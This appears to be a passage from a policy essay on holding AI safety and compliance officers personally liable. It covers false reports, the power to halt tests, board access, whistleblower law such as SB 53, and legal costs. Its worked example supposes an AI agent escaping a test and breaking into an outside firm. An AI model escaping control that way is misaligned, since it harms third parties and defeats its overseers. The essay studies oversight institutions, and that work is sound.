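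This reasoning applies to deliberate lies. Punishing honest mistakes too would make signed statements less useful, because officers would qualify each one until it conveyed very little. New York's acknowledgment of noncompliance reduces this problem by giving officers a truthful statement to sign when their company has not complied.

A safety officer's statement is harder to check than a compliance officer's. She may have to estimate the chance that an AI agent will escape. An estimate of 1% is dishonest if she believed the chance was 10%, but an escape does not by itself make the estimate false. The best evidence of what she believed is what she wrote at the time, so the law must not make her afraid to write it down.

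The SolarWinds case had this effect on some people in the industry. In a 2018 presentation, Brown warned colleagues that the company's security left its critical assets in "a very vulnerable state". Security officers ought to give such warnings, but the SEC quoted this one to argue that he knew the company's public statements were wrong. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes fears that such cases would turn honest risk assessments into evidence against officers and discourage them from documenting weaknesses.

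The law could reverse the incentive by making a specific written warning a defence for the person who wrote it. The safety officer's request would then protect her from liability and expose the chief executive to it. Some officers would respond by warning about everything, and an executive who receives 300 warnings cannot tell which one matters. A warning should therefore count as a defence only if it names a precaution and explains why that precaution is worth its cost.

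### Whether liability helps an officer say no

An officer who could go to prison for signing has a strong reason to refuse, and her boss can't easily call her unreasonable. Tsetis says that when he ran a supplement company, personal responsibility made him willing to slow down or refuse even when money was at stake. But he was in charge of that company, and a compliance officer who refuses may lose the job to someone who will sign.

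Liability can also make an officer pause tests too often. In the earlier example, each pause cost the developer $500,000, and a justified one saved $2.6 million. Suppose the developer runs 100 tests a year and ten of them need a precaution that nobody has ordered. An officer using her best judgment pauses the 20 most worrying tests and catches eight of the ten. Those pauses cost $10 million and save $20.8 million. An officer who will be punished for any test that goes wrong pauses all 100. She catches all ten, but the pauses cost $50 million and save only $26 million, leaving the developer $24 million worse off than if it had no officer.

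Excessive reporting is a smaller problem. The Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, found in 2019 that fear of prosecution contributed to the large number of poor-quality reports about money laundering. The National Crime Agency received about 460,000 reports in the year to March 2018 and about 860,000 in the year to March 2023, though the growth of online banking probably explains much of the increase. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so even if each reported 80 episodes, the number California alleges at OpenAI, a small team of officials could read them all.

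Personal liability might lead good candidates to refuse the post. The City Bar Association says that enforcement cases drive compliance officers into consulting or legal work, where they run less personal risk, and lead those who stay to withdraw from the firm's decisions. Its framework gives no figures for how often this happens. The danger seems greater in AI because most people who can do the safety job could earn as much or more in research. A developer might then fill the post with someone too inexperienced to see the risk or too poor to turn the job down.

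On balance, the argument from credibility justifies holding officers liable for lying, but the other two arguments justify much less. Officers' knowledge is a good reason to require them to report what they find. The threat of punishment strengthens their position only if they already have the power to refuse and are protected when they do.

### Five versions of the worked case

Whether an officer should be personally liable depends on what the officer did. The table shows what consequences the officer should face in each case, on the assumption that the developer also pays for the outside firm's loss.

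| What the officer did | Damages owed to the outside firm | Fine or professional ban | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned the chief executive and was overruled | No | No | No |
| Never looked for the danger | No | Yes, if she had the means to look | No |
| Signed a report he knew was false | Yes, if the lie helped cause the loss | Yes | Possible |
| Signed a false report in good faith | No | Only if he made no reasonable checks | No |
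| Could have halted the test and did not | No | Yes, if the decision was unreasonable | No |

The safety officer who warned the chief executive did her job. Penalizing her would punish the conduct the law is most meant to encourage, and would teach her successor to give warnings in conversation rather than in writing. If the law also gave her a safe way to report the chief executive's refusal to act to the board and she didn't use it, the board could reasonably treat that as poor performance. She still should not be fined, because the chief executive had all the information he needed when he made the bad decision.

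An officer who never investigated is in a worse position, even though she knew less, because if ignorance protected her, her safest course would be to investigate nothing. But a regulator has to ask whether she could have investigated. If she had two assistants and 300 experiments a year to cover, she would have to choose which to examine, and a sensible choice might still miss the dangerous one.

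She should also have asked for more help. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Steven Smith, the money-laundering reporting officer at the British arm of Sonali Bank, £17,900 and banned him from such jobs. It criticised him, among other things, for not impressing on senior managers the need for more resources. It is fair to expect this of an officer who can reach the board, but harsh to expect it of one whose requests go only to the manager who keeps refusing them. Britain's criminal offence would be too severe for AI safety officers, because banks have decades of guidance on what laundering looks like, whereas experts still disagree about which signs in a model's behaviour should cause alarm.

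The compliance officer who knowingly signed a false report deserves the heaviest penalty. If the report went to a regulator, he should face prosecution whether or not anyone was hurt. Pressure from the chief executive might reduce his sentence but does not excuse him, and a chief executive who asked for the lie should face the same charge. The outside firm cannot say that the report deceived it, because it never saw the report. But if the board would have stopped the test had it known about the missing control, the lie helped to cause the firm's loss, and the officer should share liability with the developer.

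Good faith should always clear a compliance officer of lying, but not always of neglect. If the officer asked the engineers for evidence, sampled their records and had no reason to suspect that anything was missing, he should face no penalty if one engineer had deceived him. If he just copied the engineers' assurance into his report, he is in a similar position to Carlos Abarca, the TSB executive whom British regulators fined for relying on a supplier's letter. An honest officer also has to correct the report once he learns that it is wrong. Part of the case against Sullivan was that he did not correct earlier statements about encryption after the 2016 breach.

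The last officer most resembles Haider, but failing to halt the test is not enough to make her liable. Her liability also depends on what she reasonably believed at the time. The pause and the precaution would together have cost $1.5 million. If she put the chance of an intrusion at 10%, they would have prevented $3.6 million of expected loss, so she should have stopped the test. If she had good reason to put the chance at 2%, they would have prevented only $720,000 of expected loss, so she was right to let the test run, even if the agent escaped. A regulator should ban her if she thought the danger was serious and gave way because the chief executive wanted results by Friday. The same standard would apply to the release of a model, where the loss would be larger and delay would usually cost more.

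Existing tort law may differ from the table on damages. In California, company directors who control a hazard and carelessly leave it alone can be personally liable to the people it injures, and a court might apply similar reasoning to an officer with a power to halt. A new statute should therefore state that the developer pays damages for these officers' careless decisions. Otherwise, damages could bankrupt an officer who was given this power to make the public safer.

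### Power to halt and access to the board

Liability for neglect is fair only if an officer has enough power and protection to do the job. The power to pause a test or release until the board decides is the most important of these. A pause can cost the company far more than the $500,000 in the earlier example if a competitor releases its model first. This power also makes the officer easier to hold liable, because she can no longer say that the decision belonged to someone else. Haider's authority over the Canadian outlets was the main reason the case against him was so strong.

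Giving an officer direct access to the board and the regulator costs little money, though the regulator needs someone who can understand what she reports. The more serious drawback is a loss of trust, since researchers may tell her less if they think she will repeat it to the government, and executives may stop inviting her to meetings. A duty on employees to give her the information she requests would help, but it would not bring back casual conversations, where problems often first come up.

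### Protection from dismissal and retaliation

An officer who can lose her job for saying no will say it less often. A legislature could leave her removal to the board committee, give her a fixed three-year term, and require a stated reason for ending it early, such as incompetence or misconduct. The developer may then have to keep a poor officer or pay her to leave. If she earned $600,000 a year and the committee wanted to replace her after one year without proving a reason, the developer might owe her the remaining $1.2 million. That is less than the precaution in the worked case would save on average in a single test.

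Whistleblower laws protect officers who report their concerns. California's SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes a safety officer but may leave out an engineer who notices a problem by accident. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and normally report the concerns to directors and officers every quarter.

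In a lawsuit, the employee must show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees. These are strong protections, and the one for internal reports is especially useful because, as the City Bar Association notes, the whistleblower laws that compliance officers rely on do not cover internal reporting.

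SB 53 protects only reports of breaches of the act or dangers from catastrophic risks, so it may not cover a report about the chief executive's refusal. The safety officer would have to argue that the same weak controls could let an agent cause much worse harm than a $40 million loss.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would help her more. It would protect someone who reported a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the failure broke no law. She would still have to persuade a court that a likely break-in at one company endangered the public. If she won, she could get her job back and receive double her lost pay. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft federal bill would also protect whistleblowers. Crowell & Moring says that Scott Wiener, who wrote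 SB 53 and won a seat in Congress in November, plans similar protections.

Companies pay to investigate mistaken complaints, and an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work can make a complaint to delay the dismissal. Reports about AI also pose an unusual problem, because they may include model weights, ways around a safeguard or instructions for a dangerous task. The law should protect disclosures of that material only when they go to a regulator equipped to keep it secret.

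### Legal costs and the reasonable-steps defence

Even an officer who did nothing wrong may need years of legal help. The SEC's case against Brown lasted just over two years. Delaware law allows a company to pay an employee's legal costs in most such cases, but requires it to pay only for certain senior officers who successfully defend themselves. Since 2021 that group has consisted mainly of people in posts such as chief executive and chief financial officer, so it probably excludes most safety officers. Directors' and officers' insurance may also exclude them, depending on how the policy defines an officer.

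A safety officer should therefore have a written promise that the developer will pay for a lawyer she chooses, as the bills arrive. Developers can easily afford this. But the promise weakens the deterrent, and would weaken it too much if it also covered penalties for dishonesty. Under a sensible limit, the developer could pay for her defence and for any damages over an honest mistake, but would have to recover the money if a court found that she had lied, and could never pay a fine for her.

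The safety officer also needs the protection that British senior managers have, under which the regulator must prove that they did not take reasonable steps. If she had to prove that she did, she might need to reconstruct hundreds of decisions after an accident. Some negligent officers will escape liability under this rule, particularly in the early years, before anyone has settled what competent work looks like. Officers will also spend time recording their reasons, as British bankers do. A regulator could limit the paperwork by saying in advance which decisions need a written explanation, such as approving a test after someone has objected to it.
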